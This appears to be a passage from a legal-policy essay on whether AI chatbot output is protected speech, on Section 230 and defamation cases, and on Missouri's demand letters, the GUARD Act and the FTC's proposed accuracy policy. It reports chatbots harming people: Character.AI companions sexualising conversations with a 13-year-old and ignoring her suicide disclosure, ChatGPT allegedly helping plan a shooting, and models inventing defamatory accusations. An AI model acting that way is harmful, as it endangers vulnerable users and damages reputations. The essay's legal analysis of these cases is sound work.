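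People on Kazaryan's side worry that a government that can order safer chemistry answers could also order friendlier political ones. Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center took a middle position at a September 2026 panel, saying that neither extreme is correct and that some of what developers do to create chatbots is expressive (Congressional Internet Caucus Academy, 2026).

That seems right, and it suggests examining each training choice separately. Deciding how a model should discuss abortion is close to setting a newspaper's editorial policy, while training it not to reveal credit card numbers is closer to quality control. Salib makes a similar comparison about the people who rate a model's answers during training. Their ratings might express a view about an idea, or they might resemble a factory worker's rejection of a faulty brake part. Training against suicide encouragement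 falls somewhere between these, and Kazaryan's filing offers no way to classify it. She did not need to draw that line in a two-page filing about a proposal on ideology, but anyone applying her premise to safety rules would have to.

### The case that nobody is speaking

Salib's main argument is that protected speech requires someone with speech rights to communicate something, and that nobody does so through a chatbot's answer.

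He considers the developer first. A video game designer builds a game to convey a message, whereas the makers of GPT-4 wanted a system that could produce almost any text. It can describe the mating habits of the western corn rootworm, a subject on which probably nobody at OpenAI has anything to say. Training gives a model values much as parents give values to their children. If a mother teaches her child to be kind and the child says "I love Aunt Jennifer", the mother has not said it, and she may dislike Jennifer.

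Salib also argues that the answer is not the user's speech. If Amber asks Betty for a haiku about fettuccine, the poem is Betty's speech until Amber adopts it, for example by reciting it in the street. The answer is not protected as the AI's own speech because the AI has no constitutional rights, just as the First Amendment does not protect the speech of a Belgian in Belgium. Finally, companies have speech rights only because the people in them do, so a company cannot claim the answer as its speech if none of those people could.

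This is a strong objection to treating every answer as the developer's expression, but it is weaker where a company has deliberately trained a position into its model. Eugene Volokh, a First Amendment scholar, said in a discussion at the Hoover Institution that evidence of companies slanting output towards an ideology may be bad for customer relations, but it suggests that they are expressing themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic also publish long documents on how their models should behave, which show the values and manner the companies intend but rarely what they intend a particular sentence to say.

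Salib and Kazaryan both accept that people have a First Amendment interest in hearing AI output, but they disagree about how strong that interest is. Salib thinks it is weak when the speaker has no rights. His main precedent is Kleindienst v. Mandel (1972), in which the government had refused entry to a Belgian Marxist whom Stanford had invited to speak. The American academics who wanted to hear him lost the case.

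Kazaryan has the better precedent on that question. The propaganda in Lamont also came from foreigners abroad, and the American addressee won. Mandel concerned control of the border, where courts give the government unusual latitude. Courts have no comparable reason to defer to a state that limits what its residents can read on their own phones.

Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025) raise a more radical objection in *Intentionally Unintentional*. They argue that a language model's output is not speech, because the model only predicts which words are likely to come next and has no intention to communicate. On this view, users have at most a weak right to receive the output. They limit the argument to general-purpose models and concede that output may be speech when a developer directs the model to produce something particular.

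If chatbot output is not speech and users have no right to receive it, the First Amendment would not block a law that forbids chatbots to criticise the governor, even though the law's whole purpose is to control what people learn about the governor. Iorio described this kind of control over information and viewpoints as probably the largest First Amendment danger in the field. Any theory that permits such a law is flawed, whatever the truth about a model's intentions. Salib's theory handles this case better because it leaves listeners some protection.

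Both sides sometimes overstate what was settled by the leading ruling, Garcia v. Character Technologies. Megan Garcia sued the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI after her 14-year-old son killed himself. She alleged that its chatbots had led him to confuse fiction with reality. The company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that its users had a right to receive the chatbots' speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway agreed that the company could raise its users' rights, but she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the output was speech. She thought the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model qualify as speech.

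Conway could have reconsidered once she had more evidence, but the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. A similar dispute is now before another federal court. The widow of a man who died in a shooting at Florida State University says that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack and that OpenAI cannot rely on the First Amendment, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. If that court decides the output was speech, it may still have to decide whether helping with a specific crime falls within an exception to First Amendment protection.

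### One false statement in three forms

If a Facebook user falsely posts that a plumber called Ana Ruiz went to prison for stealing from her customers, Ruiz can sue the user. Section 230 protects Facebook, even if she complained and it left the post up.

If Facebook's feed recommended the post to thousands of Ruiz's neighbours, most appeals courts would still apply Section 230, because the accusation came from the user. Under Anderson, Ruiz could sue over the recommendation itself. But the recommendation adds nothing false about her, so she would have to argue that Facebook repeated the accusation by spreading it. Facebook's constitutional defence for the feed is also uncertain, given Judge Davila's ruling in Meta v. Bonta.

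In the third form, a neighbour asks Meta's chatbot about local plumbers, and the chatbot writes that Ruiz went to prison. If the model made this up, Meta probably loses the shield, because the accusation didn't come from a user or another website. Calvert's comparison of a feed to an anthology doesn't help Meta here, since its own model wrote the accusation. Kazaryan reaches much the same conclusion in her explainer.

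Meta would then rely on the First Amendment. In *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, Volokh (2024) thinks AI output is likely to be protected but remains subject to defamation law. Ruiz would therefore have to prove fault, which for a private person generally means showing that Meta was negligent. A senator would have to prove actual malice, which is very hard when nobody at the company read the sentence before it appeared. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI against Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement. The court found neither negligence nor actual malice, and noted that the journalist who received the answer had not believed it.

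An early-stage Delaware case may show how a company's design choices affect whether it is at fault. On 24 July 2026 Judge Meghan Adams let the conservative activist Robby Starbuck proceed with a suit over false sexual assault accusations that he attributes to Google's Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). She applied ordinary defamation precedents and left the new questions for later.

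Starbuck also alleges that Google deliberately biased the model against him, which he says he learned from the chatbot. A chatbot's account of its own programming is poor evidence, but Adams declined to dismiss the theory before the parties had exchanged documents. If Starbuck could prove it, that would help him show malice. It would also be evidence of what Kazaryan calls editorial discretion, since Google would have shaped the model to produce the output Google wanted.

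The same problem arises under Section 230. A company strengthens its First Amendment defence by saying that its training data, instructions and policies make an answer its own expression. But Section 230 doesn't protect a company that helped create the content, so this argument undermines its claim to that protection. To claim it, the company would have to say that the model merely passed on what others had provided, which would leave it little expression of its own to defend under the First Amendment.

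The listener argument avoids the contradiction, because a company can defend its users' right to receive an answer without claiming to be the answer's author. But it doesn't restore the company's liability shield, because a company can be responsible for creating a sentence it never meant to express.

Losing Section 230 would not make developers liable for every mistake. In *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, Tyler Tone (2026) of FIRE wants courts to treat general information from chatbots as the Ninth Circuit treated a mushroom guide in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*. Two people needed liver transplants after trusting the guide, but the court rejected their claims against the publisher, holding that the ideas in a book are not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. Tone cites a tracker listing nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers, and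 he fears that broad liability would lead developers to keep chatbots from discussing whole subjects.

That fear is reasonable, particularly for medical and legal questions. But Putnam did not write the mushroom guide, and the ruling on negligence concerned a publisher's duty to check an author's facts. A developer that calls a chatbot's answers its own expression puts itself closer to the author's position, so that part of Winter helps it less.

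### Whether Section 230 should cover any AI output

At the Cato Institute event in February 2026, law professor Jess Miers warned against denying AI systems Section 230 protection altogether. In Kazaryan's explainer, liability depends on who created or shared the content. The two positions are compatible because AI systems do many things besides generating made-up accusations.

If a chatbot accurately quotes a customer's review of Ruiz, the customer provided the information. If a user tells the chatbot to write that Ruiz went to prison, the user supplied the lie, and the company can at least argue that it did not materially contribute to it. But if an AI summary drops the "not" from "Ruiz did not go to prison", the service itself has created the libel, as in the Ninth Circuit's example of the careless editor. A blanket exclusion would treat all three cases alike. Depending on its wording,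 it might also remove protection from sites that use AI to filter spam.

Miers went further in 2023, when she argued that Section 230 should protect ChatGPT because its output depends on users' prompts and on text that other people wrote. By that reasoning, Section 230 would also protect human authors, who answer questions using what they have read. The case-by-case approach is better, but working out where a sentence came from may require discovery, and avoiding discovery is much of what makes Section 230 valuable to companies.

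Kazaryan treated the question as open when she spoke to The Guardian about Sora, OpenAI's video app. Users were making videos of dead celebrities, while living people had to consent before others could use their likeness. She described allowing videos of the dead as OpenAI's "way of dipping their toe in the water". Without federal legislation, she said, the uncertainty would last until the Supreme Court accepted a case, which she expected to take "another two to four years".

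The dead were a safer choice because American libel law protects only the living, though some states, including California, let heirs control certain commercial uses of a dead person's likeness. OpenAI blocked videos of Martin Luther King. According to Michigan Public (2025), the company said there were "strong free speech interests" in letting users depict historical figures, but that estates should have the final say over their likenesses.

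A Sora video is a harder case than the accusation against Ruiz because the user thinks of the scene and OpenAI's model produces the images and sound. The user has a good claim that the video is his expression, but OpenAI has a much weaker claim to Section 230 immunity, because a company that creates even part of the content can't use it.

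## Her objections to government measures on chatbots

Kazaryan's view that AI output is protected speech matters most when officials want to change a chatbot's answers or decide who may use it. Since July 2025 she has opposed a state attorney general's demand letters, a Senate bill and a federal policy proposal.

### Missouri and the ranking of presidents

In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's Republican attorney general, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta about their chatbots' answers to a single request to rank the last five presidents from best to worst on antisemitism. ChatGPT, Meta AI and Gemini had put Donald Trump last, according to his office's press release, *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*. Microsoft received a letter even though the release does not list its Copilot among the chatbots that did so.

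Bailey relied on Missouri's consumer protection law, arguing that the companies advertised their chatbots as neutral, so a chatbot trained to distort facts would deceive customers. He demanded that the companies explain whether they treated political viewpoints differently and hand over all internal records on how they select, curate or censor inputs. He also suggested that they could lose a federal "safe harbor", apparently meaning Section 230. This threat was weak because an attorney general can't repeal a federal statute, and Section 230 probably doesn't cover what a company's own chatbot makes up.

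In an op-ed, Kazaryan and Haek, a colleague at The Future of Free Speech, called the letters jawboning, or informal government pressure on private companies to suppress or change speech. They pointed out that Bailey's name was at the top of a 2023 complaint accusing the Biden administration of the same practice. Missouri, Louisiana and several individuals had sued over federal officials' efforts to get social networks to remove posts about COVID-19 and other subjects. In Murthy v. Missouri (2024), the Supreme Court held that the plaintiffs lacked standing because they had not tied their injuries to the officials' pressure, so it did not decide whether the pressure was lawful.

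Bailey could answer that his letters were a formal use of a statute he had a duty to enforce, that he published them, and that the companies could have challenged his demands in court. If a company sold a chatbot as neutral while secretly instructing it to disparage one party, it might well have deceived its customers, and an attorney general would have to ask questions to find out.

An official can have real legal authority and still use it coercively. In NRA v. Vullo (2024), the National Rifle Association alleged that a New York regulator had pressed insurers to stop doing business with it because of its gun-rights advocacy. Some of the insurance sold through the NRA was illegal in New York, so the regulator had grounds to investigate. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this did not excuse her if she had used her powers to punish the NRA's speech. Genevieve Lakier, a law professor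 at the University of Chicago, applied the same reasoning to Bailey in Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump*. She said he may enforce consumer law but may not threaten to enforce it to change how a chatbot ranks the president.

A good way to tell enforcement from coercion is to ask what would satisfy the official. If Bailey had identified a specific false claim in an advertisement, the company could have corrected it. Instead, he complained in his press release about "this new wave of censorship targeted at our President", and the obvious way to satisfy him was to move Trump up the list.

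No investigation could have shown that the ranking was false. Bailey cited the Abraham Accords and the move of the US embassy to Jerusalem. According to JTA's *Missouri's top lawyer threatens tech companies after AI chatbots rank Trump low*, the chatbots cited Trump's use of the slur "shylock" in a speech and his dinner with the white nationalist Nick Fuentes. All of these facts can be true, and the ranking depends on how much weight each one gets. Platformer also noted that Bailey had not written to xAI, which is strange for an official worried about antisemitism, because xAI's chatbot had just been calling itself "MechaHitler".

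Kazaryan's objection is therefore strong here, and the comparison with Bailey's own lawsuit is fair, even though his methods were more formal than the ones he sued over. Bailey has since left office, and the letters do not appear to have led to a lawsuit, but they may still have had an effect. Evelyn Douek of Stanford Law School told Platformer that the formal rule matters little if companies have political reasons to appease officials. None of the companies publicly defended its right to rank presidents as it liked.

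Companies that do resist may have a better chance now. According to Techdirt, a court found in April 2026 that Pam Bondi, as US attorney general, had violated the First Amendment by demanding that platforms take down speech.

### The GUARD Act

The GUARD Act, a bill from Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal, would bar anyone under 18 from using AI companions. These are chatbots that simulate friendship, emotional closeness or therapy. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026.

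Brown (2026), in *How a Bill Banning AI Companions for Kids*, an article for the libertarian magazine Reason, described the main provisions:

- Every chatbot user would need an account, and opening one would require proof of age.
- Chatbots would have to state that they are not human at the start of each conversation and every 30 minutes after that.
- They would also have to state that they do not provide medical, legal, financial or psychological services, and could not claim to be licensed professionals.
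- Offering a chatbot with reckless disregard for the risk that it would draw minors into sexually explicit conduct would be an offence, with a penalty of up to $250,000.

Kazaryan objected to the age checks, telling The Hill that requiring government ID or something equivalent from anyone who wants to use a chatbot burdens "every adult, not just minors". Adults who have to prove their identity may not ask about an abortion, a debt or a drinking problem if they don't want a record of who asked. Her objection follows from users' right to receive information.

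Supporters of the bill cite harm that children have already suffered. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation's *Victory! The GUARD Act Advances Out of Committee* describes Juliana, a 13-year-old who confided in Character.AI's chatbots for weeks. The conversations became sexual, and when she told a chatbot that she was going to write a suicide letter, it did not direct her to her parents or emergency services. She later killed herself, and her family sued. The organisation argues that such deaths result from the chatbots' design, because companions keep users engaged by affirming whatever they say and taking the place of friends and family. This is particularly harmful, it argues, to someone still learning how to have relationships.

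This is a serious argument for protecting children, and a burden on adults does not automatically defeat it. In Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornography sites check visitors' ages. The Court accepted that the checks burden adults but treated that burden as incidental to keeping minors from material the state may lawfully deny them. Kazaryan does not address this ruling in her short statement to The Hill.

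Paxton may not be enough to justify the GUARD Act, however, because most conversations with companion chatbots are not pornographic. In Brown v. Entertainment Merchants (2011), the Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, holding that a state can't invent new categories of speech to keep from children. A court would have to decide whether a companion is like a violent game or is different because a child can become attached to it. If Congress can't keep teenagers from using companions, it has much less reason to require age checks for adults.

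Some of the worst harms can be prevented without age checks. The bill would also penalise companies for offering chatbots that promote suicide, and a company can train a chatbot not to do that for users of any age. Emotional dependence is harder to address this way, since an adult may reasonably choose a companion that a 13-year-old shouldn't have.

The disclosures raise the problem of compelled speech, which occurs when the government forces a private party to speak. Under Zauderer (1985), courts are lenient towards plain factual disclosures, such as those on meat labels, so "I am not a human" should pass easily. The statement that a chatbot does not provide psychological services is more doubtful, because a clinic might offer a chatbot that does, and the law would then require a false statement.

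Lawmakers later narrowed the bill. According to the digital rights group EFF, the revised version focuses on chatbots that engage with users' emotional disclosures or present a persistent character, so it should no longer cover nearly every chatbot and AI search tool. It accepts more ways to prove age, including financial records and age-verified app store accounts, but still ties them to a person's real identity. The maximum fine rose from $100,000 to $250,000 per violation. EFF worries that a customer service chatbot that responds kindly to a frustrated customer might still count as a companion, and that small developers would block teenagers rather than risk the fine.

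Kazaryan's claim about every American who wants to use a chatbot fits the bill's earlier text better. Under the narrower version, her objection applies to adults who want a companion chatbot and an uncertain number who use something similar. These adults still have an interest in privacy, perhaps a stronger one than most users because of what people tell companions. Neither version would give parents a right to opt out for their own children.

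Even some senators who voted for the bill wanted changes. Alex Padilla, a Democrat, raised the privacy and security risks of age checks, and Ted Cruz, a Republican, worried that it might keep minors from using helpful chatbots. In June Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced an alternative, the SAFE KIDS Act, which emphasises safety, privacy and parents' involvement, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026).

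The House passed its own package of child safety bills on 29 June, as PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reported. In August a Senate committee advanced four other proposals, some of them on chatbots, and several senators called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. The GUARD Act does not appear to have reached a vote in the full Senate, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

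### The FTC and undisclosed ideology

On 1 July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on what it calls the suppression of accuracy in AI systems. President Trump had ordered the agency in December 2025 to issue one. The commissioners voted 2–0 to seek comments on the draft (FTC, 2026).

Under the FTC's long-standing test, a company deceives consumers if its statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead people acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their decisions. The agency reasons that AI companies market their systems as aiming for the best possible answer, and that consumers believe them. It concludes that a company that secretly trains its model to pursue some other objective misleads consumers about something that matters to them. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) describes one of the agency's examples, a model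 trained to override accurate answers to correct "historical injustices".

Ordinary mistakes caused by technical limits would not count as deception. Motive would make no difference, so the company could not defend itself by saying it was complying with state law. It could avoid liability by telling users about the objective, but a line in the terms of service would not be enough.

Chatbots pose a real problem for consumers. According to a figure the FTC cites, users accept AI answers without checking them more than 90% of the time. *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, adds that users can't inspect a model's training data or see what influenced an answer. Someone who asks a chatbot about a loan can't know whether the company trained it to favour a particular lender.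 Even the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026), which led a group of 21 attorneys general in opposing the proposal, agreed that consumers rely on what AI companies say about their models and that the law may hold those companies to account.

In her comment for The Future of Free Speech, Kazaryan objects first that the FTC would end up judging the truth and ideology of answers to contested questions. She cites United States v. Alvarez (2012), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals and refused to recognise a general exception for false speech.

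The FTC could reply that it would judge a company's hidden objective, not the answer itself. This works in some cases. If a company advertises that its hiring tool ignores race, but its engineers have instructed it to consider race, the agency can prove deception from the instructions without deciding who should get the job. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, recommends limiting the policy to verifiable matters like this. He directed the FTC's policy planning office from 2018 to 2021 and supports the agency's basic position that AI companies must not deceive consumers.

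The draft has no such limit. The agency would also have to decide which objectives count as ideological, and it concedes that this line "may be difficult to draw". Sayyed points out that the draft's examples of improper steering include equity and "left-wing ideology", while a footnote exempts refusals made for cybersecurity. An undisclosed refusal can frustrate a user just as much as an undisclosed concern for equity. So Kazaryan is right about the draft, though a narrower version could address much of her objection.

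She also argues that government may not compel "balance" from a private speaker, citing *Miami Herald v. Tornillo*. The FTC would not directly order balanced answers, because a company could keep its objective and disclose it, but the required disclosure may itself be compelled speech. Her former colleagues Szóka, Jung and Boulton argue in *Comments of TechFreedom* (2026) that the First Amendment bars it. I think Sayyed's more moderate view is better. Under it, the FTC could accept a factual notice such as "we train this model to avoid stereotypes", but could not make a company announce that it puts ideology before accuracy, because that statement would express the government's opinion of the company's choices.

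Her third objection is that the FTC can police falsifiable claims but can't turn general marketing language into a guarantee, particularly when companies warn that answers may be wrong. The FTC quotes slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner" and "Like an expert in your pocket". Lawyers call such language puffery because no reasonable buyer takes it literally. Szóka and colleagues found much stronger promises in the *Encyclopedia Americana* of 1922, which offered readers "scholarly impartiality" without political or religious prejudice. They note that the FTC has sued encyclopedia publishers over their sales practices but has never policed encyclopedias for objectivity.

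The warnings help her argument less, because a notice that a chatbot makes mistakes does not disclose deliberate steering and would not excuse it. She also cites Illinois v. Telemarketing Associates (2003), in which the Supreme Court said that calling something fraud does not remove constitutional limits. But the Court also let Illinois pursue its fraud claims against fundraisers who had allegedly misled donors about how much of their money would reach a charity, so the case supports the FTC whenever a company has made a specific false promise.

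Finally, Kazaryan argues that the statement would chill speech even though it is not binding, because companies afraid of liability would tune their models to suit whichever administration was in power. She gives no example of a company that has done so, but the prediction is plausible because quietly changing a model costs much less than defending an investigation. A company that changes its model may also never get a court ruling on whether the FTC was right. According to Techdirt, a federal court found in May 2026 that the FTC's investigation of a transgender health non-profit violated the First Amendment, and the agency sued the organisation a month later.

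The proposal also targets state laws. The FTC argues that federal law overrides state laws to the extent that they make companies deceive consumers, and it names Colorado's AI Act, which could make developers liable for discriminatory results. In a press release from The Future of Free Speech (2026), Kazaryan said the FTC condemns state efforts to dictate AI output and then claims "that very power for the federal government". Sayyed adds that under the FTC's own reasoning, the conflict with Colorado mostly disappears, because a company could follow the state's law and tell its users so.

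The comment period for the FTC's proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) closed on 31 July. The Federal Register still listed the statement as a proposal at the end of August, and the FTC does not appear to have issued a final version since.

### Objections to both parties

In all three disputes, officials started with something government may regulate, either deceptive advertising or children's safety. Each time, Kazaryan objected that the measure would also give officials influence over lawful speech, whether by changing a chatbot's answers or by making adults identify themselves before asking a question.

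Her objections don't follow party lines. Bailey is a Republican and Trump's appointees run the FTC, but the GUARD Act has sponsors from both parties, and every Democrat on the Judiciary Committee voted for it. She and Haek also used a complaint about the Biden administration's conduct as the standard for judging Bailey's. Her allies on the FTC proposal included the 21 attorneys general, all Democrats, and the Washington Legal Foundation, which usually defends free enterprise and published *WLF Urges FTC to Withdraw Unconstitutional "Ideological Bias" Proposal* (2026).

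Kazaryan warned that every later administration would inherit the FTC's precedent. The slogans in the draft include xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion". If the FTC can treat that description as a promise, a Democratic commission could investigate Elon Musk's company for answers that were too conservative.
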